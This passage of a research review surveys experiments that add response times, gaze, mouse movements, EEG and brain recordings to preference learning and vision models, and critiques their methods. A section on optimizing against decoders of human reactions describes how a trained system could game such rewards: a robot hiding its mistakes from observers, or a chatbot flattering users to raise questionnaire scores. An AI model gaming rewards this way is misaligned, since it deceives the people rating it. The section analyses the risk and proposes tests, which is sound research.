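| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand human choices greatly improved the models' accuracy, which had been barely better than chance. But a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, reached 78% after fitting to the same choices, so a language model's general knowledge didn't improve accuracy on this narrow task. The test also used the same people and the same three attributes as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models would make more human-like choices about anything else.

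In another version, people could flip a coin instead of choosing. Before fine-tuning, the models never flipped. Afterward they often did, but they were poor at predicting when people would. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the same dilemma can leave one person undecided and not another.

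These choices closely resemble preference labels, except that people compared two patients instead of two model answers. The study shows that direct moral judgments can change a model's choices in a narrow domain, but leaves open whether indirect signals such as similarity judgments or brain scans would add anything. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the full distribution of people's answers, as is done with soft labels for pictures, which might help with indecision.

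## Experiments that add response times, gaze or brain signals to preference labels

An indirect signal can supplement a preference label instead of replacing it. While an annotator picks the better of two answers, researchers can also record how long the choice takes, which sentences the annotator looks at longest, and how the mouse moves. They can then measure what the signal adds by training one model on the labels alone and another on the labels plus the signal. This comparison is more direct than most of those above, although several of the studies simulated the signal instead of recording it.

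### What a response time adds to a choice

Psychologists often explain quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person's evidence about options A and B starts at zero and fluctuates at random, but on average it drifts towards the better option. The rate of drift, d, is the difference between the two options' rewards. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a boundary at 1/2 first, and B if it reaches −1/2 first. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

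P(A chosen) = sigmoid(d)

mean decision time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the drift-diffusion model makes the usual prediction about choices and adds one about time.

| Reward difference d | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.062 |

It is hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one by choices alone. When d doubles from 4 to 8, the probability of choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, and ten answers to the same question would probably be unanimous in either case, but the mean response time almost halves. For weak preferences, with d between 0 and 1, the choice probability changes a lot and the mean response time hardly changes.

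Choices and times together give d directly. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the mean choice divided by the mean time equals 2d. For d = 4, this is 0.964 / 0.1205, or 8. Times alone can't show which option someone prefers, because equally strong preferences for A and for B lead to equally quick answers. The studies below therefore combine times with labels.

Several things make response times harder to interpret in practice. Individual times vary widely around the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 when d is 4, so one quick answer is weak evidence of a strong preference. More cautious people, whom the model represents with boundaries further from zero, answer more slowly but more consistently, and their choices alone look just like those of less cautious people with stronger preferences. The recorded time also includes reading the options and pressing a button. This extra time may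 be short and stable when someone chooses between two snacks, but reading two long chatbot answers can take much longer than deciding between them.

### Theorems and simulations

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), Shen Li, Yuyang Zhang and colleagues used the ratio of mean choice to mean response time to estimate a person's reward function from many pairs of options. In their example, users of an online shop skip almost every product, so their choices are nearly all the same, but a user who hesitates before skipping a product probably dislikes it less than one who skips it at once.

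They proved that the information in a choice falls quickly towards zero as preferences get stronger, while the choice and its response time together remain more informative. For weak preferences, their theorem gives only a bound, which does not settle whether response times help. In simulations, adding response times helped little when preferences were weak but did no harm.

They then simulated a system with a fixed amount of time to find a person's favourite option. A system that uses only choices learns most from close comparisons, but people take longest to answer those. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, and generated new answers from the fitted models. Adding response times consistently reduced the error rate, even when the system did not know how much of each recorded time was spent on reading and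 pressing buttons. However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results show how much response times help if the model is right.

Taking a ratio also has a weakness. When each pair of options appears only once, as is common in RLHF, researchers have to estimate the mean time from other pairs, and any error in that estimate carries over to the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is much less sensitive to this error. They put the boundaries at plus and minus 1, so that the reward difference r is simply the mean choice divided by the mean time. For each comparison, the loss is

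[Y − (T − t) r₀ − r t]²

where Y is the choice (1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the estimated mean time for that pair, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, for instance from labels alone.

Suppose the true r is 2, which makes the mean choice 0.964 and the mean time 0.482. If the estimated mean time is 10% too high, dividing the mean choice by it gives 1.82, which is 9% too low. Now suppose r₀ is also wrong, at 1.8. Minimising the new loss gives 1.98, which is only 1% too low. The remaining error is much smaller because it depends on the product of the two original errors, which are both small.

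For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the error from labels alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with their loss grows only polynomially. Their simulations were consistent with this. One simulation used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of images people had generated from text prompts, but the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times from another model's scores instead of recording them from people.

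Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, made weaker assumptions. Their method uses only the order of response times, and only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. If an annotator answers one comparison in two seconds and another in six, the reward model should put a larger gap between the two answers in the first. For these two comparisons, with gaps g₁ and g₂ in favour of the preferred answer, training maximises

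exp(g₁) / [exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1] × exp(g₂) / [exp(g₂) + 1]

The first factor is the probability that the quicker comparison has the stronger preference. The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, so training also teaches the model to score the preferred answer higher than the other. If the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

With simulated response times, this method predicted choices and preference strength better than labels alone. It needed only 61–83% as many comparisons to match the label-only method, even when the simulated annotators worked at different speeds.

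### Response times from real annotators

The gains seen in simulation did not appear when Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on recorded response times. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four annotations for each pair. Adding response times gave poor results on both new MultiPref comparisons and RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

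The researchers suggest that the annotation process hid the signal. Besides choosing an answer, the crowdworkers had to rate how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their decision. The recorded time therefore included a lot of work that had little to do with how hard the choice was. A simpler annotation page might give better results, but the time spent reading long answers would still be a problem.

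The same method also worked when the order came from how many of the four annotators agreed. The reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than with ordinary training, and it needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the ordinary model. Using the annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. So the method can use a good measure of preference strength, but the best one here required several preference labels per pair, which cost more to collect than one.

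A random order also improved accuracy on new MultiPref comparisons, but not on RewardBench 2. Shuffled neural recordings similarly helped some of the vision models.

### Annotators with different preferences

Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose two thirds of annotators mildly prefer answer A, with d = 1.5, and the other third strongly prefer B, with d = −5. The average d is −0.67, which favours B. But annotators pick A 55% of the time, so a reward model trained on pooled labels scores A higher. Response times reflect the difference in preference strength that the labels leave out, since the people who prefer B take less than half as long to answer, on average, as those who prefer A.

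Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turned this into a method that gives quick choices more weight than slow ones. They proved that it converges on the average preference even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once. It can also estimate where the boundaries are from the response times, but it assumes they are the same for everyone. In simulations, its error kept falling as the data grew, while the error from labels alone levelled off.

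They then tested it on recorded choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. The target was the average weight that people gave to money and to delay. The estimate from 5,000 anonymous choices with response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an angle of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993–0.994 (about 6.5 degrees) for choices alone.

The researchers had calculated that target from choices alone, by fitting each person's preferences separately and averaging the results. This may be simpler than recording response times if a developer knows who gave each label and has enough labels from each annotator. The new method is more useful when annotators are anonymous or give few labels.

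The method also makes a normative assumption about whose preferences count for more. If everyone has the same boundaries, a quick answer indicates a strong preference, and giving it more weight is fair to people who care more. But if some people are just less cautious, the method gives them more influence because they are hasty. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. Annotators who knew how the method worked could also gain influence by answering faster.

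Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, wanted a model to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without further training, instead of averaging preferences. They proved that a simplified transformer cannot always make this prediction from labels alone, even with unlimited examples, but that it can if it also receives response times averaged over people with the same preferences.

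The paper overstates the theorem when it describes adaptation from labels alone as fundamentally impossible. The limit comes from the simplified transformer, which averages the examples and then applies a fixed linear map that can't undo the nonlinear relationship between rewards and choices. In the same setting, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's reward function from enough varied choices.

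The table shows how often models correctly predicted the next choice of people from the training population and of people from a different group.

| Data and model | People | Labels alone | Labels and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simplified transformer | Same population | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Simulated, simplified transformer | Different group | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | Same population | 92.5% | 90.5% |
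| Simulated, GPT-2 | Different group | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Human food choices, GPT-2 | Same population | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Human food choices, GPT-2 | Different group | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the simulations, adding response times made predictions worse for familiar kinds of people and much better for unfamiliar ones. With data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, response times improved predictions in both cases. For unfamiliar kinds of people, the gain was 7.4 points when the model had 16 choices as input before each prediction, and 2.4 points when it had only four.

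This is the best evidence so far that recorded response times can improve predictions of people's preferences. But the models with and without response times also learned from different targets, which might explain some of the gain. Training on shuffled times would show how much. The task also suits the drift-diffusion model unusually well, because choosing a snack takes little reading, and the model's inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods.

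### Gaze that a model predicted

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added predicted gaze data to reward models instead of recording eye movements. Their method, GazeReward, passes each prompt and answer to an existing model that predicts reading behavior, such as how long readers look at each word in total and how long their first look lasts. The reward model receives these predictions along with the text.

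The tests used three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets of human preferences and several ways of adding the estimates. Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations.

| Dataset | Text alone | Text and predicted gaze, best version for each model |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5–66.3% | 70.2–71.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3–54.7% | 58.7–62.4% |

The test sets contained only 416 and 364 pairs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. On RewardBench, a separate test, adding predicted gaze raised one model's accuracy from 41.2% to 60.5%. The paper describes this as a 46.9% gain, but the original score was below the 50% expected from guessing.

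It is unclear what the gaze estimates contributed. The gaze-prediction model receives the same text as the reward model, so its output can't show how a particular annotator reacted to a particular answer. But it was trained on recordings of people reading, so it might supply general knowledge about which words hold readers' attention, much as AligNet's teacher model did about similarity. The extra inputs and trainable layters might also have helped regardless of what the gaze estimates contained. Replacing the estimates with random numbers, or with simple properties such as word length, would separate these explanations.

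### Mouse movements and gaze from real users

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test with recorded mouse and gaze signals. After quality checks, the dataset contained 1,336 sets of questions from 59 online workers, who asked chatbots about topics they had chosen. In about half of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. A website recorded mouse position and estimated gaze from the worker's webcam about ten times per second.

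The researchers trained reward models to predict these preferences from the text, from the recorded behaviour or from both. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the eight models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

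| Information the reward model used | Correct predictions | Change in answer score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55.5% | +0.12 |
| Gaze | 60.9% | +0.11 |
| Mouse | 62.7% | +0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | +0.19 |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 59.0% | +0.20 |
| None (workers' own labels) | Not applicable | +0.11 |

The models in the second to fourth rows did not use the text of the answers, but they could use basic facts about them, such as length. They still predicted preferences better than the text model, partly because the preferences were hard to predict from text. The answers came from capable chatbots and the workers knew little about the topics, so even Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted only 53% of preferences correctly.

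People tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to read further into them. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through, and gaze data mattered more for short ones.

The 64.2% accuracy is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still better than text. Some features also covered the time when workers marked their preferences, so the mouse position may have partly revealed the answer.

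Adding gaze to mouse data made the reward model's predictions more accurate but made training with it less effective. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to noise in the gaze data. A developer who chose the more accurate reward model would therefore have picked the worse one for training.

Training on the workers' own labels also led to a smaller improvement than training on predictions from mouse movements. But the researchers used a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions, and they could not weight the labels this way. The result therefore does not show that mouse movements reflect people's preferences better than their own statements do. Training on mouse and gaze data also did better than training on text-based predictions in a check with human judges, but the check covered one language model and 30 prompts, and the judges often disagreed.

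### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic change in voltage called an error-related potential, which EEG can detect. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles such as a lemon or a cereal box.

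A decoder estimated the probability that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an error response, and the robot received

reward = 1 − probability of an error response

For example, if the decoder gave a probability of 30%, the reward was 0.7. Kim combined this with a sparse reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions. One comparison used only the sparse reward and the penalty. Another added a dense reward, which an engineer had designed to guide the robot along a good path throughout the task.

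| Reward | Success early in training | Success midway | Success late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse and EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Sparse and dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The EEG came from 12 people, and the decoder was right 70–90% of the time for most of them. The robot therefore learned from a fairly inaccurate decoder, although results varied a lot between people and training runs. Giving the EEG reward more weight improved the results further. Kim did not test the EEG reward without the sparse reward or compare it with explicit human feedback, such as pressing a button when the robot makes a mistake.

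The larger problem is that Kim trained the simulated arm by replaying EEG recordings from an older experiment, in which people had watched a different robot. Those recordings can't contain a judgment of the simulated arm's movements, so Kim needed some rule for when to replay an error response. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that the brain responses of a person watching this robot would have given it the information it needed.

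An error response, like a reward prediction error, depends on what the observer expects, so someone used to a careless robot may no longer react when it passes too close to a glass. Donoso's proposal to record annotators while they read a language model's answers would face similar problems, with the added difficulty that an answer has no single moment when a mistake becomes visible.

### Optimizing a model against a decoder of human reactions

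Response-time methods use human reactions only to interpret labels for answers that already exist. Kim's method uses the decoded reaction as the reward, so a system could increase its reward by changing the reaction without doing the task better. For example, a robot might learn to make its mistakes where the person can't see them. A chatbot trained to keep people reading to the end might learn to put the most important information in the last sentence.

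Random errors in a decoder are less dangerous than errors a model can learn to cause. If a decoder's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with answer quality, and both follow a bell curve, picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers still improves quality by about 0.75 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect decoder. With the second kind, stronger training produces more errors, and the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

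The experiments above could not have revealed this problem. Chang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers for one round, so the reward model never scored the new answers that the language models learned to write. Kim's robot could not influence recordings made years earlier.

Chang and colleagues' reward model also needs people's reactions as input, so each further round of training would require showing users the new answers and recording their reactions. This is slow and expensive, but it keeps real people involved. A developer could instead predict the reactions from the text, as GazeReward does, but the language model could then exploit the predictor's mistakes.

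The problem remains when people are asked directly. In October 2026, researchers proposed a reward based on a questionnaire about perceived value alignment, which is how far people feel that a system shares their values. They did not test it in training. A model could raise its score by agreeing with each user's opinions, even if its advice went against the user's interests.

Researchers could measure the risk by training several copies of a model against the same decoder with increasing strength, then asking new people to fact-check the answers before rating them. If the decoder's scores kept rising with stronger training while the ratings fell, the model would be exploiting the decoder. Repeating the test with a reward model trained on the same people's preference labels would show which signal stays more reliable as training gets stronger.

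## Comparisons across existing models, and the risk of overfitting

The experiments above changed how a model was trained and measured the effect. Researchers can also take many existing models, measure how closely each one resembles people or monkeys, and check whether the closer ones perform better. This requires no new training, but most of the models compared were never trained on psychological or neural data, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether such data helps.

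### A U-shaped relation between alignment and learning

Sucholutsky and Griffiths began with a communication problem. Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. She describes it by answering triplet questions, such as whether it is more like a dog or a canoe, and Bob uses her answers to place it among the objects he knows. If the two disagree on a share ε of triplets, that share of her answers will mislead him. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

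C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| Agreement between Alice and Bob | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The last row is the same as the first because Bob can reverse every answer if he knows that most of them mislead him. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models with very high or very low representational alignment learn new categories from a few examples and models in between struggle to.

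Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image classifiers, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The most and least aligned models did learn better from few examples than models with average alignment. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture followed the same pattern:

| Pictures | Five most aligned models | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
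| Unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but each column contains only five models, and the most aligned ones may simply have been better classifiers. After correcting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the researchers found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.24 between robustness and a model's squared distance from average alignment, which expl ​ains at most 6% of the remaining variation. Alignment predicted one-shot learning better. It accounted for about 20% of the variation on everyday photographs, less on pictures of clothing, and least on handwritten digits.

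The U shape in the data may also differ from the one in the theory. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement with people, while the test put it at the models' average alignment, which need not be 50%. There is also no obvious way for a poorly aligned network to detect that it should reverse the information it receives. The left side of the U more likely reflects which model families happen to fall there. For example, all the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of how they were pretrained.

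Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that developers who can't achieve high alignment might do better to avoid alignment altogether, since a partial increase could move a model into the dip. The AligNet experiments give little support for this. They raised alignment in models that started with low alignment, and one-shot learning improved in most cases.

### Robust networks that differ from people and monkeys

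In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether more human-like vision models are harder to attack. They used 118 models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare models with brains and behaviour. They attacked each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, allowing each pixel to change by up to a quarter, a half or one brightness step on the usual 256-level scale.

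Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average behavioural scores explained 7.1%, and the relation was significant only for the weakest attack. Engineering benchmarks, such as accuracy on distorted pictures, were better predictors, explaining up to 27%. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness to the stronger attacks. The best predictors were mostly benchmarks involving texture, including ones that measure whether a model classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else.

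Hoak and colleagues excluded seven models whose first layers imitate V1, because AutoAttack would not run on them. These models alter or hide the gradients that many attacks use, which can make a network look more robust than it is. The researchers suggest that earlier reports may therefore have overstated these models' robustness.

The relation could still be strong in the other direction, with robust models being more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* tested this by comparing how networks and monkeys separate categories. For pictures of cars and chairs, for example, the researchers would find the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two categories. Each picture's position along that direction measures how car-like the network's response to it is. They did the same with recordings from the monkeys'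 V4 and IT. If the same cars are ambiguous for a network and a monkey, the pictures' positions in the two will correlate.

| Comparison with monkeys | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less like the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The adversarially trained networks were much more like each other (0.69) than like the monkeys, so adversarial training seems to push networks towards a shared solution that differs from the monkeys'. The 0.57 is a rough benchmark because the recordings came from only two animals, with 100 neurons each, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.29 is probably large enough for the conclusion to hold.

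For a November 2026 experiment reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. One might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten judging each picture.

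The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because the two used to make each picture always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have done much better than the rest. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier with human-like categories scored about 86%, far above any of the four.

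Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often, but with 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance. Reznik and colleagues also did not test ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. Their results show that a large gap remains between networks and people after adversarial training, but they do not show that the training fails to narrow it.

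### What a correlation across models leaves open

Suppose networks trained on a million photographs match human judgments on 60% of triplets and recognise 20% of difficult pictures, while networks trained on a billion match on 70% and recognise 50%. Alignment and robustness would correlate strongly across all these networks, even if the extra photographs caused both to increase. Fitting one of the networks trained on a million photographs to similarity judgments might then raise its agreement to 70% but leave its accuracy on difficult pictures at 20%.

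This worry is realistic because Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, or training a network to imitate another one, tended to increase both alignment and few-shot learning performance. Correcting for ImageNet accuracy removes such influences only to the extent that they affect ImageNet accuracy. Models in the same family also tend to have similar scores, so 491 models provide much less evidence than 491 independent ones would.

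Weak correlations are no better as evidence that human data does *not* help. Existing models differ in alignment mostly by accident, and those differences may have little in common with what a network would learn from neural recordings. The results on adversarially trained networks show that a network can become robust without becoming more like a monkey, but making a network more brain-like may still be another way to make it robust. Testing that requires changing the training, as Dapello and colleagues did with recordings from IT.

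### Measures of human-likeness often disagree

These comparisons also depend on how researchers measure resemblance. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compares 69 Brain-Score metrics across 80 vision models and reports an average correlation between pairs of metrics of only 0.198. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but related metrics, such as different measures of the inferior temporal cortex, tended to agree.

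They also tested 42 models on two measures from outside Brain-Score. A model's accuracy in predicting people's odd-one-out choices was more closely related to its V1 scores than to its scores on other behavioural tests, which is surprising because those choices are supposed to reflect what objects mean to people. The match between a model's attention and the parts of a picture that people considered important did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

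Combining the metrics into one score doesn't solve the problem. Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores, and behavioural scores vary more, so they influence the ranking more. A model that scored 0.60 on behaviour and 0.30 on neural data would have a higher average than one that scored 0.40 and 0.45, although it would be much worse at predicting neural data. In Brain-Score's actual ranking, the top two models overall were only 71st and 75th on neural scores. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of just 0.47 with the original.

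A claim that training made a model "more human-like" therefore means little unless the researchers say which measure they used. Ideally, they should choose it in advance, because if they tested all 69 metrics at the usual 5% level, about three would change significantly by chance even if training had no real effect.

### How a large model can fit any recording

Neural predictivity has a more basic problem when there are few trials. Each participant in Xiao and colleagues' study had 70 logic problems, and a language model of about 7 billion parameters typically represents each problem with 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear map from one layer to one voxel has a weight for each of those numbers. Fitting it means solving 70 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which almost always have infinitely many exact solutions. The map would fit random numbers as well as it fits the brain recording.

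The same thing happens on a small scale with two trials and three features:

| Trial | Features | Brain response | Prediction with weights (5, −3, 0) | Prediction with weights (0, −8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| New | 1, 1, 0 | Unknown | 2 | −8 |

Both sets of weights fit the recorded trials perfectly, but they make very different predictions for the new one. Researchers usually deal with this by penalising large weights:

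loss = Σ (recorded response − predicted response)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The squared weights add up to 34 in the first set and 89 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Penalising large weights often improves predictions, but it can't guarantee that the chosen weights are right. The fit to the training trials will still overstate the map's accuracy, so researchers need to test the map on data it was not fitted to.

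### What held-out data can show

*Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, a study of language models and fMRI, used a typical design. The researchers fitted each map on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the other 20%, and did this five times, holding out different sentences each time. A map that had only memorised its training data would score about zero on the held-out sentences.

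How much a good score means depends on what was new in the test:

| New in the test | What could still raise the score |
|---|---|
| Trials only | Memory of the response to each picture or sentence |
| Stimuli | Close resemblance to training stimuli; habits of the same people |
| People | Familiar stimuli, unless those are new too |
| Task | Features that the old and new tasks happen to share |

Suppose a monkey sees 50 pictures ten times each, and the researchers leave out one viewing of every picture. A model that only numbers the pictures from 1 to 50 could predict the responses to the missing viewings about as well as the noise allows, because it can store the average response to each picture, but it could not predict the response to a 51st picture. Brain recordings made during stories have a subtler version of this problem. The blood response lasts for several seconds, so brain images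 recorded close together are similar, and a randomly chosen test image will usually have near-copies in the training data. Leaving out whole stories, as Moussa and colleagues did, largely avoids this.

New stimuli are a better test, but they usually resemble the old ones. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which tested 38 vision models, points out that researchers typically take training and test pictures from the same kind of material, such as photographs of natural objects. A map that works well on new photographs may not work on drawings.

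Models can perform much worse with new people or new tasks. Rajabi and colleagues' EEG decoder did so with new people, and Oh and Gobet's small models did so in new experiments. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, networks predicted IT neurons less well during an active recognition task than during passive viewing, even in the same monkeys. The drop was larger late in the response, 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when signals have had time to travel back and forth between brain areas.

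Held-out prediction also can't show how a model behaves when it has to act on its own outputs, which is where critics found Centaur lacking. The test data stop being held out if researchers use them to choose the best layer, penalty or set of features, as Chang and colleagues did with their mouse and gaze features.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

A map can pass a careful held-out test and still give the wrong answer about which model is most like people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, showed this with the THINGS odd-one-out answers, using a method called model recovery:

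1. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models so that it predicted 4.5 million human answers as well as possible, and adjusted its randomness to match how much people disagree.
2. They picked one of the 20 and had it generate artificial answers, as if it were the human participants.
3. They fitted all 20 models to the artificial answers from scratch and tested them on new pictures.
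4. They checked whether the model that had generated the answers came out on top.

They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size. The right model won more often with more data, but always less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. This is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, so the comparison has some value. But the errors were systematic, with some models winning too often on answers they had not generated, so more data would probably not help much.

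The transformation causes the problem. For a network with 1,000 features, it is a matrix of a million adjustable numbers, which can change which pictures the network treats as similar. Fitting every model to the same answers reduces the differences that would have distinguished them. Avitan and Golan found a sharp trade-off in which more flexible transformations predicted people's answers better but made it harder to identify the right model.

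In the simulations, the correct model was always among the 20 candidates. Real studies are in a worse position, because no existing network is a correct model of human vision. This undermines the claim that the network that best fits human judgments after a transformation such as gLocal or AligNet was the most human-like to begin with. It doesn't undermine the use of these methods to improve a network, since their value depends on how well the resulting network performs.

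### Predicting the network from the brain

Neural predictivity measures only how well a network predicts the activity of neurons. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, neuroscientists at York University in Toronto, also tested how well neurons predict the network's activity, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

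The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks explained about 50% of the variation in the responses of macaque IT neurons, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons at all. Predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's worked equally well in both directions.

A test that only predicts brain responses from a network could miss features that the brain lacks. If a network has 1,000 features and only 100 match IT, a linear map from the network to the brain can ignore the other 900 and still predict IT responses very well, while a map from the brain to the network has to account for all 1,000. The classifier may well rely on the 900, including any that an attacker could exploit. Brain-tuning through a linear map might have the same weakness, improving the predictions without removing the features that brains lack.

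The unpredictable units also seem to be less relevant to how animals and people see. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units neurons predicted best were better than the units they predicted worst at predicting how well humans and macaques told objects apart. However, electrodes record only a small fraction of IT, so some of the "unpredictable" units could correspond to unrecorded neurons. The comparison between monkeys makes this less likely, but an equally small sample of another monkey's neurons is not a perfect stand-in for a network with far more units.

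*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) notes that Muzellec and Kar found higher reverse predictivity in adversarially trained networks, whereas the study of how monkeys separate categories found no improvement. These findings could both be true if adversarial training removes brittle features that brains don't have, without making the network confuse the same cars and chairs as a monkey does.

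### The dispute over predictive brain models

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts the brain also helps explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain. These are large networks trained on huge amounts of neural data, and the teams hope they will keep improving as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or started building one in 2026. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation also requires modelling the body.

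Mineault starts from the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representation of the world. If brains converge on it too, neuroscientists could just wait for AI to improve. He argues that convergence is a good default assumption, but that the exceptions are substantial and are what researchers need to study. The share of variation in IT neurons that vision networks explain has stayed at about half for around ten years, and Mineault sees no sign that larger datasets will close the gap. He cites a 2025 study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which networks' behaviour kept becoming more human-like with more data, while their match with neurons levelled off.

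Others doubt that prediction is the right goal. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares predictive AI models to the epicycles that let astronomers predict the planets' movements for a thousand years without knowing why they moved. It cites a transformer that could predict simulated orbits but had not learned the laws behind them. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, takes a middle position. She argues that AI models were not built to explain the brain, but researchers can alter them and study the effects, much as biologists do with mice or flies.

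An unexplained but accurate predictor may be good enough as a training signal, as long as the model being trained stays close to the conditions under which the predictor was accurate. Reinforcement learning tends to push the model away from those conditions, and a predictor that fit the data without capturing the underlying process, as epicycles did for planetary motion, could then be badly wrong.

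### Controls for a convincing study

- **The same model with and without the human signal.** Both versions should start from the same weights and get the same amount of training, with several random seeds for each.
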